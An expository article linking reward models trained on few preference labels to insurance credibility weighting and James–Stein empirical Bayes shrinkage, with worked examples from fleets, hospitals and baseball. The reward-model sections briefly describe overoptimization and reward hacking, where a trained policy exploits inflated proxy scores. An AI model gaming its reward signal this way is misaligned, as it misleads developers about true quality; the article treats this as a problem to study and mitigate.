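# Credibility Weighting and Empirical Bayes Shrinkage for Reward Models with Few Labels

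## Reward models and the problem of few labels

A reward model is trained on people's preferences between pieces of text to give a response a numerical score. Developers use these scores in place of human judgments to train a language model or to choose among its outputs. People can label only a tiny share of the responses a language model might write, so most scores are generalized from labels on other responses, sometimes very few. Actuaries and statisticians have long handled estimates based on little data by moving each one toward the average of similar cases, and moving it further the less data there is. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and insurers call their version credibility weighting. When the amount of shrinkage is itself estimated from the data of many similar cases, the method is a form of empirical Bayes.

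### From labels to scores

Preference labels are usually comparisons. A labeler sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one, which is easier than writing a good answer or scoring a single response. Some interfaces ask for a graded choice, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers most often keep only the direction of the preference, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The labels are expensive. Lambert considers a contract of about $500,000 small, and describes the resulting data as sparse relative to the complexity of what they have to represent.

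To get from choices to scores, developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking by paired comparison. The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a positive strength and sets the chance that A beats B to A's strength divided by the sum of the two. With each strength written as e^r, where r is the score, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

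A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means that A wins about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means about 95%. Predicted preferences depend only on the gap, and Zhao (2026) proves in *From Approximation to Emergence* that adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of them. A score of 4.2 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the score of another response to the same prompt.

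The reward model itself is normally a pretrained language model with its last layer swapped for a small one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the logistic loss, which for one comparison is

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Minimizing the average loss is the same as maximum likelihood estimation, which finds the scores that make people's actual choices most probable. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that if only the last layer is trained, this is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two feature vectors. The vectors are long (4,096 numbers for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, 12,288 for GPT-3), and in practice developers usually train the rest of the network too, so the model has a great deal of freedom to fit whatever the labels happen to contain.

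### From scores to behavior

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n, which samples n responses from the language model and keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-n leaves the language model unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning updates it to make high-scoring responses more probable. In reinforcement learning, the language model is called the policy.

Developers rarely train the policy to maximize the score alone. They subtract a penalty for its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this stage. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here, it is the average, over responses sampled from the new policy, of the logarithm of each response's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference. It is zero when the two policies agree. The objective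 is the average score minus β times the divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

Zhao derives an exact solution to this objective. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. When β is 1, scoring 3 points above another response multiplies a response's relative odds by about 20. When β is 0.5, the factor is about 400. The same exponential applies to errors in the score.

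Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, samples several responses to one prompt and scores each of them. According to Lambert, it then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the training signal. GRPO therefore doesn't need a second network to predict how well the policy should do on that prompt.

Whichever method developers use, they maximize a stand-in for quality, called the proxy score. In experiments, researchers compare it with a gold score, which represents true quality and which the policy never trains on. The gold score often comes from a stronger reward model. In the best-known result of this kind, recounted in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimizing the proxy score hard enough can eventually lower the gold score. This is usually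 called overoptimization.

### Thinly labeled regions

A thinly labeled region is a kind of prompt, response or rater for which the training data hold few labels.

Rare prompts are the clearest case. A data set of everyday chat might contain only a dozen questions about drug interactions, but the reward model will still score answers to the next one. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a paper on training reasoning models, reports that prompts unlike those in the reward model's own data often led to unstable training or collapse, so its developers went back to drawing prompts from the preference data. They also removed mathematics prompts after an early run that included them lost 2% on a competition mathematics benchmark. The mathematics result is weaker evidence about the effect of few labels, because a reward model may score proofs badly however many labels it has.

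A response can be unusual even when the prompt is ordinary. Zhao uses length as an example. Suppose labelers prefer detailed answers because the short ones they saw left out important qualifications. The reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and the policy may then write answers longer than almost any the labelers compared. The labels were sound for the answers people compared, but the reward model extrapolates from them to much longer ones, where the preference may not hold.

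Labels can also be scarce for an individual person. A new user who has pressed thumbs-up four times has given a personalized system four labels. This scarcity is not visible in the standard formula, which treats all labelers as if they shared one set of preferences, an assumption that Liu and colleagues question. Once a system tries to estimate what each rater likes, it has few labels for almost every rater.

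The boundaries between regions are partly a matter of choice. If each pair of responses is its own region, nearly every region is thin. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) note in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that practical data sets tend to have one label, or at most a few, for each pair. Most scores are still usable because similar pairs have labels too. Thinness matters when those similar pairs also lack labels, and which pairs count as similar is a modeling decision.

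### Too few labels, or labels that disagree

A model's estimate of a preference can be uncertain because there is little evidence or because people really do disagree. More labels would reduce only the first kind of uncertainty, which researchers call epistemic. If 1,000 raters compare two jokes and 500 choose each, there is excellent evidence that the score gap is close to zero. If only three raters compare two jokes and all choose the first, the evidence is poor even though the raters agree perfectly.

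Epistemic uncertainty and disagreement among raters call for different measurements. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) estimates epistemic uncertainty from the spread among several separately trained networks, and disagreement from the spread among several people's ratings of the same action. Measuring disagreement this way requires repeated labels, which many data sets lack. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) had to seek out data sets with several annotations per comparison, and used four. With only one label per pair, a label from a lone dissenter can look the same as one from an evenly split population.

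A noisier question takes more labels to settle. Some of this noise is better described as differences in raters' expertise and values, and Zhao warns that a majority label can hide serious harm to a minority. The distinction matters for shrinkage because the method has to estimate how much of the difference between two groups is real and how much comes from having few labels.

### Three wins out of three

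In a simple example, labelers compare response A with response B three times and choose A every time. If d is the score gap r(A) − r(B), the probability of those three choices is sigmoid(d)³.

| Score gap d | Predicted chance that A wins once | Probability of three wins in three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 73% | 39% |
| 3 | 95% | 86% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 98% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.99% |

The log-likelihood in the right-hand column keeps rising as the gap d grows, because its slope, 3 × (1 − sigmoid(d)), is positive at every finite gap. Maximum likelihood therefore sends the gap to infinity and the predicted chance that A wins to 100%.

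But three straight wins are weak evidence. If raters had no preference between the two responses, A would still win all three comparisons one time in eight, and one response or the other would win all three one time in four. Out of 1,000 evenly matched pairs with three labels each, about 250 would get an infinite estimated gap.

*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2004) treats the possible lack of finite estimates as a drawback of the model and gives a procedure for finding where it occurs. Finite estimates exist only if, however one splits the items into two groups, some member of the second group has beaten some member of the first. This exact condition goes back to Ford in 1957, and *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) restates it. For two responses, it means that each must have won at least once. If each response has its own free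 score and appears in only one pair, the condition can never hold with one label per pair.

In practice, a trained network's scores stay finite. The network uses the same parameters to score every response, so widening the gap for one pair also shifts the scores of other pairs, whose labels limit the change. Developers also tend to stop after a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting. Some methods limit the scores explicitly. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) penalizes departures from a prior and proves that the best solution is then finite. Without such a penalty, the size of the scores depends on the learning rate, the length of training and how easily the network's features distinguish A from B. The number of labels also has some effect, since each label moves the score once, but nobody can infer that number from the score.

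The problem also arises when the estimate is finite. Suppose A won two comparisons out of three. The maximum likelihood gap is log 2, about 0.69. If A won 200 out of 300, the gap would be the same, but the standard error would be about 0.12 instead of 1.22. The first result is quite compatible with B being the better response, while the second is not. A standard reward model outputs a single number in each case, without a standard error. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for attaching uncertainty to reward models, starts from the observation that most approaches output a point score and leave out the epistemic uncertainty that comes from limited feedback.

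### What optimization does to a thin estimate

Optimizing against a reward model makes its scoring errors matter more. Best-of-n keeps the response with the top score, and reinforcement learning shifts probability toward high-scoring responses, so a response whose high score comes from three labels that were favorable by chance is selected or reinforced more often than the evidence justifies. If the model only had to rank responses like the ones people labeled, a few wrong scores on unusual responses would hardly matter, because they would be rare and average accuracy would stay high.

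*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three options, whose true values are 1, 0 and 0. Labelers compare the first option with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. The third option has a 27% chance of winning that one comparison. If it does, its estimated score is infinitely far above the first option's, and a policy that follows the scores chooses an option worth 0, despite the 1,000 labels on the other pair. In the other 73% of cases, the estimated gap is also infinite, but it favors the first option, so the error doesn't harm the policy's decision.

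Reinforcement learning adds a second difficulty because the policy changes which responses the reward model has to score. People labeled responses from an earlier policy, but as training goes on, the new policy may often produce outputs that were rare or absent in those data. Liu and colleagues stress that good accuracy on the old distribution doesn't guarantee good accuracy on the new one. The regions with few labels can therefore shift during training, so a developer can't map them in advance. Training can move the policy into these regions, and is most likely to do so where the scores happen to be too high. Developers respond by collecting fresh labels on the current model's outputs, which addresses the cause but requires more labels. Lambert cites 14 stages of data collection for Llama 2.

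The KL penalty offers limited help because it measures distance from the reference policy, not distance to the nearest label. On a prompt about drug interactions, a policy can stay close to its reference and still be trained on scores that almost no labels support. The penalty also can't offset an infinite reward gap. Fisch and colleagues show that if a response appears certain to win in the data, the losing response's probability goes to zero for any finite penalty weight β. Their fuller analysis concerns direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In that setting, β can slow convergence to the degenerate solution but doesn't change the solution itself.

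Failure is not inevitable. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tracked a reward during reinforcement learning of a small language model and checked 25,600 of the policy's own answers per run against an answer key. The reward's predicted probabilities differed from the true success rates by 0.074 on average, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the same model, and the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. *Nemotron-Cascade* found that larger reward models were more resilient to unfamiliar outputs. The first result comes from questions with checkable answers. Open-ended quality is harder to judge, and developers rely most on preference labels there.

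### The question and the evidence that bears on it

Reward models and other preference learners might be less overconfident if they pulled scores based on little data toward a group average, as actuaries do for a policyholder with a short record. The example with three options shows that whether shrinkage makes the scores more accurate is a separate question from whether it changes which response wins. Moving every candidate's score by the same proportion toward the same average can substantially reduce the error without changing the ranking.

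Mathematical results can answer both parts outright, but only under assumptions about how the groups resemble one another. In experiments with simulated labelers, a gold reward model supplies the preferences, so researchers can check estimates against the truth, but the simulated labeler is more consistent than any person. Tests of uncertainty estimates measure whether a reward model is more uncertain where it makes mistakes, which matters because a method that shrinks estimates more when evidence is weak needs a way to identify weak evidence. Reanalysis of real raters' data can show whether shrunken estimates predict held-out ratings. Training runs are closest to what developers care about but are the hardest to interpret, since something other than shrinkage may have improved the final policy.

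## Credibility weighting in insurance

An insurer has to set next year's premium for a fleet of delivery vans. The fleet had 5 claims in 20 car-years (a car-year is one vehicle on the books for one year), which is a rate of 0.25. The insurer's whole portfolio averages 0.10. The fleet's drivers may really be worse than average, or they may have had bad luck. If the insurer charges for a rate of 0.25 and the drivers are ordinary, the customer will go to a competitor. If it charges for 0.10 and the drivers are bad, it will lose money. Actuaries compromise with a weighted average:

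estimate = Z × (the group's own average) + (1 − Z) × (the complement).

The credibility factor Z is a number between 0 and 1, and the complement is a reference value, here the portfolio average. Most of credibility theory is about how to choose these two numbers.

### The limited-fluctuation rule

The oldest method starts by determining how much data a group needs before the insurer can rely on that group's record alone. Mowbray studied this question in 1914 for employers' payrolls. The textbook chapter *Credibility and Bonus-Malus* gives the requirement that the group's average must fall within a fraction r of its true mean with probability at least p. Common choices are 90% for p and 5% for r. A normally distributed average falls within 1.645 standard errors of its mean 90% of the time, so 1.645 standard errors must be at most 5% of the mean.

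For claim counts, actuaries usually assume a Poisson distribution, in which a count with expected value λ has a standard deviation of √λ. The condition is then 1.645 × √λ ≤ 0.05 × λ, which gives λ ≥ (1.645/0.05)², or about 1,082 claims. A group that reaches this standard has "full credibility", and its Z is 1.

A smaller group with n claims gets Z = √(n/1,082). The square root keeps the noise at the level the standard permits. The standard error of the small group's average, as a fraction of the mean, is √(1,082/n) times that of a group that just meets the standard, and multiplying the average by Z cancels this factor. The fleet with 5 claims gets a Z of 0.07 and an estimated rate of 0.11.

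The main weakness of this rule is that Z doesn't depend on how much the groups' true rates differ. If every fleet had the same true rate, the portfolio average would be the best estimate for all of them, and Z should be 0 even for a fleet with 5,000 claims. If true rates ranged from 0.01 to 1, five claims in 20 car-years would be quite informative, and 0.07 would be far too low. Choosing p and r also requires judgment, and the rule limits how much an estimate fluctuates but doesn't minimize its error.

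### Bühlmann's formula

American actuaries also used a different rule, Z = V/(V + k), where V is the volume of data and k is a constant. In *Experience Rating and Credibility* (1967), Bühlmann remarked on how well it worked and derived it without assuming a particular distribution.

Suppose each group has an unobserved true mean, and these true means vary around an overall mean m with variance τ². Observations within a group vary around its true mean with variance v, averaged across groups. The actuary sees n independent observations from one group and estimates its true mean as a + b × (the group's observed average), choosing a and b to minimize the expected squared error.

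The estimate should be right on average across groups, which requires a = (1 − b) × m. This already makes it a weighted average of the group's record and the overall mean, so b is the credibility factor Z. Its error then has two uncorrelated parts. One is Z times the chance error in the group's average, which has variance v/n. The other is (1 − Z) times the distance between the group's true mean and m, which has variance τ². Therefore

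expected squared error = Z² × v/n + (1 − Z)² × τ².

Setting the derivative with respect to Z to zero gives Z × v/n = (1 − Z) × τ², and so

Z = n/(n + K), where K = v/τ².

K is the within-group variance divided by the between-group variance. It is also the number of observations at which a group's own record gets half the weight. K increases with the noise in single observations and decreases as groups differ more.

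Substituting the best Z into the error formula gives an expected squared error that is Z times that of the group's own average and 1 − Z times that of the overall mean. When Z is 0.2, the weighted estimate has 80% less expected squared error than the group's own average and 20% less than the overall mean.

Bühlmann's linear formula approximates a Bayesian posterior mean. He preferred to justify using that mean by a condition Paul Thyrion had suggested to him: the premiums from all the risks with the same claims record should together cover those risks' claims. The posterior mean meets this condition exactly. It also minimizes squared error, but Bühlmann didn't think that was a sufficient reason to use it. Thyrion's condition corresponds to calibration in machine learning, which means that among all cases with a prediction of 0.13, the average outcome is 0.13.

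### Unequal exposure

In 1970 Bühlmann and Straub extended the formula to groups of different sizes. They assumed that the variance of an observed rate is inversely proportional to its exposure, which can be measured in units such as car-years or premium. The credibility factor becomes Z = w/(w + K), where w is the group's total exposure.

Suppose K is 80 car-years for the insurer's fleets. For Poisson claims, the within-group variance of one car-year equals the mean rate, 0.10, so the between-group variance must be 0.10/80 = 0.00125. In other words, the fleets' true rates have a standard deviation of about 0.035. The van fleet's Z is 20/(20 + 80) = 0.2, and its estimated rate is 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.13. Other fleets with the same observed rate of 0.25 get different estimates:

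| Car-years | Claims | Z (Bühlmann–Straub) | Estimate | Z (square-root rule) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.130 | 0.07 | 0.110 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.175 | 0.14 | 0.120 |
| 200 | 50 | 0.71 | 0.207 | 0.21 | 0.132 |
| 2,000 | 500 | 0.96 | 0.244 | 0.68 | 0.202 |
| 8,000 | 2,000 | 0.99 | 0.249 | 1.00 | 0.250 |

If the fleets' true rates were spread twice as widely, K would fall to 20 and the van fleet's estimate would rise to 0.175. The square-root columns would stay the same.

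Shrinkage can also change the ranking of fleets when their exposures differ. A fleet with 36 claims in 200 car-years has an observed rate of 0.18, which is lower than the van fleet's 0.25. After weighting, its estimate is 0.157, which is higher than the van fleet's 0.13.

Van Rijn, Weber and Merz (2026), in *Credibility Clustering for Experience Rating*, describe a case from group life insurance, where insurers sort economic sectors into risk classes. Deaths among working people are rare, so a small sector may have none in the period. Sorting by the raw ratio of observed to expected deaths puts many such sectors in the best class, and a single death can then move a small sector to the worst class. They address this by applying Bühlmann–Straub weights before sorting.

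### Estimating the two variances

The formula is useful only if the actuary knows v and τ². Bühlmann wrote in 1967 that the problem of estimating them directly from data "has not yet been attacked". Actuaries now estimate both from the portfolio.

*Credibility and Bonus-Malus* has a small data set that shows how. Three groups have four observations each:

- 14, 12, 10 and 12, with an average of 12
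- 9, 16, 15 and 12, with an average of 13
- 8, 10, 7 and 7, with an average of 8

The estimate of v is the average of the three sample variances, 4.889. The sample variance of the three group averages is 7, but this overstates τ² because averages of four observations also differ by chance. Subtracting v/4 gives an estimate of 5.778 for τ². K is then 0.846 and Z is 0.825, which moves the averages from 12, 13 and 8 to about 11.8, 12.7 and 8.5. If the subtraction gives a negative number, actuaries usually set τ² to zero, and every group gets the overall mean.

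With only three groups, the estimates of τ² and Z depend heavily on the method. Maximum likelihood divides the sum of the squared deviations of the group averages by 3 instead of 2, which lowers the estimate of τ² to 3.444 and Z to 0.738, the value printed in the chapter. More observations in each group don't solve this, because τ² describes variation among groups and the actuary needs many groups to measure it.

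For unequal exposures, let w_it be the exposure of group i in year t, w_i the group's total, w the total for all I groups, and T_i the group's number of years. X_it is the observed rate, and X̄_i and X̄ are exposure-weighted averages for the group and the portfolio. The standard estimates are

v = Σ w_it (X_it − X̄_i)² / Σ (T_i − 1),

τ² = [Σ w_i (X̄_i − X̄)² − (I − 1) v] / (w − Σ w_i²/w).

This step makes credibility weighting a form of empirical Bayes, which statisticians developed separately.

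### When the linear formula is exact

A full Bayesian analysis requires a complete prior distribution for the true rates, while Bühlmann's formula needs only their mean and variance. The two give the same answer when the posterior mean is a linear function of the data. This holds for normal observations with a normal prior, yes-or-no outcomes with a beta prior, and Poisson counts with a gamma prior.

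In the fleet example, the matching gamma prior acts like an earlier record of 8 claims in 80 car-years, and K is the exposure in that record. Adding the fleet's own 5 claims in 20 car-years gives 13 claims in 100 car-years, or 0.13 per car-year again.

With other priors, the linear formula is only an approximation. *Credibility and Bonus-Malus* considers drivers whose true yearly claim rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For a driver with three claims in three years, Z is 1/3 and the formula estimates a rate of 0.67, while the exact posterior mean is about 0.70. The approximation gets worse for extreme records. After seven claims in three years, the formula gives 1.11, although no driver in the example can have a rate above 1.

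### Choosing the complement

When a group has little data, most of its estimate comes from the complement. Raising the van fleet's Z from 0.2 to 0.3 would increase its estimated rate by 0.015. But if delivery fleets as a class average 0.18, using that figure as the complement, with K still at 80, would increase the estimate by 0.064, to 0.194.

*The Complement of Credibility* (Boor, 1996) proposes six criteria for a good complement. It should predict the group's future costs accurately and without bias, and its errors should be independent of errors in the group's own record. It should also be available, easy to compute and logically related to the group. Independence matters because a weighted average reduces error most when the errors can partly cancel. For example, if an actuary adjusts both the group's record and the complement with the same mistaken estimate of inflation, no choice of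 Z will remove the mistake.

Hierarchical credibility uses the structure of the portfolio to choose complements. An insurer can shrink the estimate for a car model toward the average for its make, and shrink the make toward the average for all cars, with separate variances at each level. The estimate for a rare model of a common make then depends mostly on the make. Ohlsson combined this approach with a regression model and illustrated it with car models at a Swedish insurer. The regression accounts for known risk factors, and the credibility weights apply to the differences that remain.

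A group with no history has a Z of 0, so its estimate is the complement. *In-Context Learning Enhanced Credibility Transformer* (Padayachy, Richman and colleagues, 2025) reports that for a new category, such as a newly released car model, insurers often substitute a mean or median or use a "missing" category. This is reasonable if the new group is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that before seeing its data the insurer has no reason to treat it differently. If the insurer knows of a difference, the complement should reflect it.

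### Recent models and their tests

Morris (2026), in *Logistic Credibility with Temporal Decay*, tested the assumption that one K suits every group. The data were yearly loss ratios (claims divided by premiums) for 96 American insurers of commercial vehicles, each treated as a single customer. Morris fitted the models on results through 2005 and tested them on 2006 and 2007.

Standard Bühlmann–Straub weighting shrank the small insurers far too much. Actual differences among them were about four times as large as predicted (90% interval 2.5 to 4.9). The single K gave a typical small insurer a Z of about 0.16, but a K fitted to small insurers alone gave 0.85. One reason is that the variance of the results fell more slowly with size than the formula assumes, so small insurers' records were less noisy than expected. *Credibility Counting the Cost*, an article for practicing actuaries, warns that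 actuaries often make the opposite error of overestimating credibility.

Morris instead sets Z = sigmoid(a + b × log exposure) and fits a and b together with the complement and the rate at which older years lose weight. When b is 1 and a is −log K, this is the Bühlmann–Straub formula. The fitted Z varied only from 0.61 to 0.67 across insurers of all sizes. For small insurers, the ratio of actual to predicted differences fell from 4.0 to 1.0. Overall exposure-weighted squared error fell by 25%, though the 90% interval runs from 7% to 42%.

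A Bühlmann–Straub model came within 2.5% of the new model's overall error when it used a separate K for each size class, a better complement and more weight on recent years. Most of the gain therefore came from dropping bad assumptions, and the logistic formula added little. In a second line of business, liability insurance, all the models performed about equally well.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) concerns exchangeability, and uses data on 648 crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars over an estimated 116 million miles in four American metropolitan areas. Ordinary Bühlmann–Straub credibility factors ranged from 0.12 for Austin to 0.46 for Phoenix. Austin's observed rate of 10.15 crashes per million miles shrank to 6.12, close to the overall rate of 5.59.

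Jang then trained a neural network to place cities near each other if they had similar roads, populations and crash histories, so that the estimate for a new city would draw most on the cities it resembled. Jang tested this by leaving out one city at a time and predicting its crashes from the other three. A model with a single rate for all cities had a total log-likelihood of −133.16 (higher is better). Treating the cities as different but exchangeable raised it to −28.19, and using the learned similarities did not improve on that, at −30.17. Much of the gain over the single rate probably came from wider predictions, since the exchangeable model also has no data on the missing city but allows its rate to differ from the others.

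Four cities are too few to judge whether learned similarities work better than simple distances between the cities' features. In simulations where the learned similarities were correct by construction, Jang needed about twelve cities for a single test to favor them 80% of the time. The median forecasts for new cities, from 0.68 to 1.18 crashes per million miles, are also far below the observed rates of 2.90 to 10.15. Jang's formula for a new city omits the effect of the software version, which multiplies the rate by about six for the version behind nearly all the crashes.

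Other researchers have put credibility weights inside neural networks. *The Credibility Transformer* (Richman, Scognamiglio and Wüthrich, 2024) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict claims on about 610,000 French motor policies. In 90% of training steps, the network predicted claims from the policy's features. In the other 10%, it used an internal summary with no information about the policy, and so learned to predict the portfolio average.

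On 67,801 test policies, the average of 20 such networks had a prediction loss of 23.711, compared with 23.783 for an average of plain networks and 24.102 for a standard regression. An earlier transformer without the credibility mechanism had already reached 23.726, so the mechanism itself may account for only a small part of the gain. Unlike actuarial shrinkage, it uses the same 90% weight for every policy, however much data there is on similar ones, and Richman and colleagues turn it off after training. The benefit came from steadier training, and keeping the mechanism on to shrink the finished predictions worsened the loss to 23.727.

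The in-context version by Padayachy and colleagues is closer to the original idea. To price a policy, the network retrieves similar policies and their claims, and weights each one's claims information by v/(v + κ), where v is how long the policy was in force and κ corresponds to K. The network's attention weights then determine how much each retrieved policy contributes. The average loss of a single network fell from 23.743 to 23.710. Averaging five networks gave 23.676, slightly worse than the 23.667 of a competing design without retrieval.

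Padayachy and colleagues also tested the network on 11 French regions absent from its training data. Predicting the same rate for everyone gave a loss of 21.091. The network without retrieval lowered the loss to 20.282 by using the other features, such as the driver's age and the type of car, and retrieval lowered it only slightly further, to 20.259. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from a good complement.

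## Stein's result and empirical Bayes

Bühlmann's formula relies on a model in which the groups' true means vary around a common average. In *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, Charles Stein (1956) proved that shrinkage can reduce total error without any such model. He considered N groups, each with an observed average equal to its true mean plus independent, normally distributed error with a variance of 1. The usual estimate of each true mean is the group's observed average, which is also the maximum likelihood estimate. Stein judged a method by the expected sum of the squared errors of all N estimates.

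With one or two groups, no method improves on the usual one for some true means without doing worse for others. With three or more groups, some methods have a lower expected total error whatever the true means are. The groups don't need to have anything to do with each other. Stein himself had expected otherwise, and thanked two colleagues for helping to "break down my conviction that the usual procedure must be admissible". (A method is inadmissible if another one is never worse and sometimes better.)

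### The James–Stein formula

Stein's first proof gave no method that anyone could recommend in practice. Five years later James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, published a simple one. If x_i is the observed average of group i, then

estimate of group i = Z × x_i, where Z = 1 − (N − 2)/S and S = Σ x_i².

This version shrinks every group toward zero. The statistician can instead use any other complement chosen in advance and measure the averages from it. When the averages lie far from the complement, S is large and Z is close to 1. If the formula gives a negative Z, replacing it with 0 lowers the expected error further.

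The expected total error of the groups' own averages is N. The expected total error of the James–Stein estimates is 2 if every true mean equals the complement, and it rises toward N as the true means move away from it. With ten groups, it is at most 6.4 when the true means are typically one standard error from the complement, and at most 9.4 when they are typically about three standard errors away. A bad complement therefore removes most of the method's advantage, but it doesn't make the expected total error higher than that of the groups' own averages.

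*Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models* (Morris and Lysy, 2012) applies the formula to heart bypass surgery results from ten New York hospitals. The results are scaled so that the statewide average is 0 and the chance error in each hospital's result has a variance of about 1. S is 11.62, so Z is 1 − 8/11.62, or 0.31. The best hospital's result falls from 2.05 to 0.64. The estimated total error falls from 10 to about 4.5, although nobody can check this against the hospitals' true means.

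### Why it works

Chance error makes the observed averages more spread out than the true means. If θ_i is the true mean of group i, x_i² is on average θ_i² + 1, so S is on average Σθ_i² + N. Multiplying every average by the same fixed Z gives

expected total error = Z² × N + (1 − Z)² × Σθ_i².

These two parts, chance error and the bias from shrinking, also appear in Bühlmann's derivation. The best Z is 1 − N/(Σθ_i² + N). Its denominator is the expected value of S. The statistician can observe S, so 1 − N/S is a natural estimate of the best Z.

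This argument is only approximate, because it treats Z as fixed when the statistician in fact calculates it from the same averages. The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* gives a short exact proof. For any estimates e_i that change smoothly with the data,

expected total error = E[Σ(x_i − e_i)²] − N + 2 × E[Σ ∂e_i/∂x_i].

To get this, one expands the squared error, which leaves a covariance between e_i and x_i. For normal errors, integration by parts turns that covariance into the average slope of e_i. Now let e_i = (1 − b/S) × x_i for some constant b. The first sum is b²/S and the slopes add up to N − b(N − 2)/S, so

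expected total error = N − [2b(N − 2) − b²] × E[1/S].

The bracket is positive for any b between 0 and 2(N − 2) and largest at b = N − 2, the James–Stein choice. With two groups, no positive b makes it positive. Unlike Bühlmann's derivation, the proof does not average over a distribution of true means.

### The prior from the data

Herbert Robbins, one of the colleagues Stein thanked, was working on a related idea. Robbins, in *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics* (1956), asked how close a statistician could get to the best Bayesian estimate without knowing the prior. His first example uses Poisson counts, which could be drivers' yearly claims. The best estimate for a driver with x claims is the average true rate of all drivers with x claims. Robbins showed that this average equals

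(x + 1) × (share of drivers with x + 1 claims) / (share of drivers with x claims).

An insurer can estimate both shares from its records. If 1,000 drivers had one claim and 200 had two, the estimate for a driver with one claim is 2 × 200/1,000, or 0.4. The formula requires no assumption about how true rates vary, but it needs many drivers. If nobody in the records had three claims, a driver with two would get an estimate of zero.

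Efron and Morris later applied Robbins's term, empirical Bayes, to the James–Stein formula. They assumed that the true means follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ². If each observed average has an error variance of σ², the statistician can estimate τ² as actuaries do, by subtracting σ² from the variance of the observed averages. The Bayesian estimate of the i-th true mean is m + Z × (x_i − m), where x_i is the observed average and Z = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

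This is the credibility factor. An average of n observations, each with variance v, has σ² = v/n, and so

Z = τ²/(τ² + v/n) = n/(n + v/τ²) = n/(n + K).

The two traditions differ slightly in how they estimate this weight. Let S now be the sum of the squared distances of the group averages from their overall average. With equal amounts of data in each group, the actuaries' estimate of τ² gives Z = 1 − (N − 1)σ²/S. This tends to shrink too much, because the average of 1/S is larger than one divided by the average of S. The James–Stein version corrects for this by shrinking less, with Z = 1 − (N − 3)σ²/S. It needs at least four groups because it also estimates the complement. In the earlier example of three groups with averages of 12, 13 and 8, the actuaries' Z was 0.825, whereas the James–Stein formula wouldn't shrink at all because N − 3 is zero. With 18 groups, the constants are 17 and 15,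 so the difference hardly matters. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) uses the same weight to adjust a reward model's scores to individual raters.

Accuracy is somewhat lower when τ² has to be estimated. With ten groups, a known complement and τ² equal to σ², the expected total error is 10 for the groups' own averages, 5 for a statistician who knows τ² and 6 for James–Stein.

### Eighteen baseball players

The best-known test of the method is in Efron and Morris (1975), *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*. They used the batting averages (hits divided by at-bats) of 18 major league players over their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict the players' averages for the rest of the season. They transformed the averages so that each had an error variance of about 1. The formula then gave a Z of 0.209, so each prediction moved about 79% of the way to the overall average.

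| Player | First 45 at-bats | James–Stein prediction | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 |
| Johnstone | .333 | .277 | .222 |
| Santo | .244 | .259 | .269 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .200 |

On the transformed scale, the total squared error was 17.56 for the players' own early averages and 5.01 for the James–Stein predictions, which were closer for 15 of the 18 players. Most of the improvement came from the complement, the overall average. Predicting that average for every player gives an error of about 5.7, so the players' individual records added only a little. Efron and Morris chose the example because they expected the method to do well on it, although they included Roberto Clemente, an unusually good hitter, as a hard case.

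All 18 players had the same number of at-bats and therefore the same Z, so shrinkage left their order unchanged and Clemente stayed first.

### Groups that shrinkage makes worse

Stein's guarantee covers only the total squared error across groups. No method can guarantee an improvement for every group whatever the true means are, because for a single group the usual estimate is admissible. Stein worked out roughly how much worse the estimate for one group can be. Suppose 99 of 100 groups have a true mean of 0 and the last has a true mean 10 standard errors from 0. Z is then about one half, and the estimate for the last group is about 5. Its squared error is about 25, compared with 1 if its own average were used, even though the total error falls from 100 to about 50.

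*Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* reports a milder case, a simulation of ten groups in which nine true means lie between −0.81 and 1.89 and the tenth is 4. Shrinkage reduced the total error from 10.12 to 8.13 but raised the tenth group's error from 1.08 to 2.04. An outlier also causes the other groups to be shrunk less, because it increases S and therefore Z. When *Partial exchangeability of the prior via shuffling* (2014) replaced Clemente's early record with an even better one, the James–Stein formula shrank every player less.

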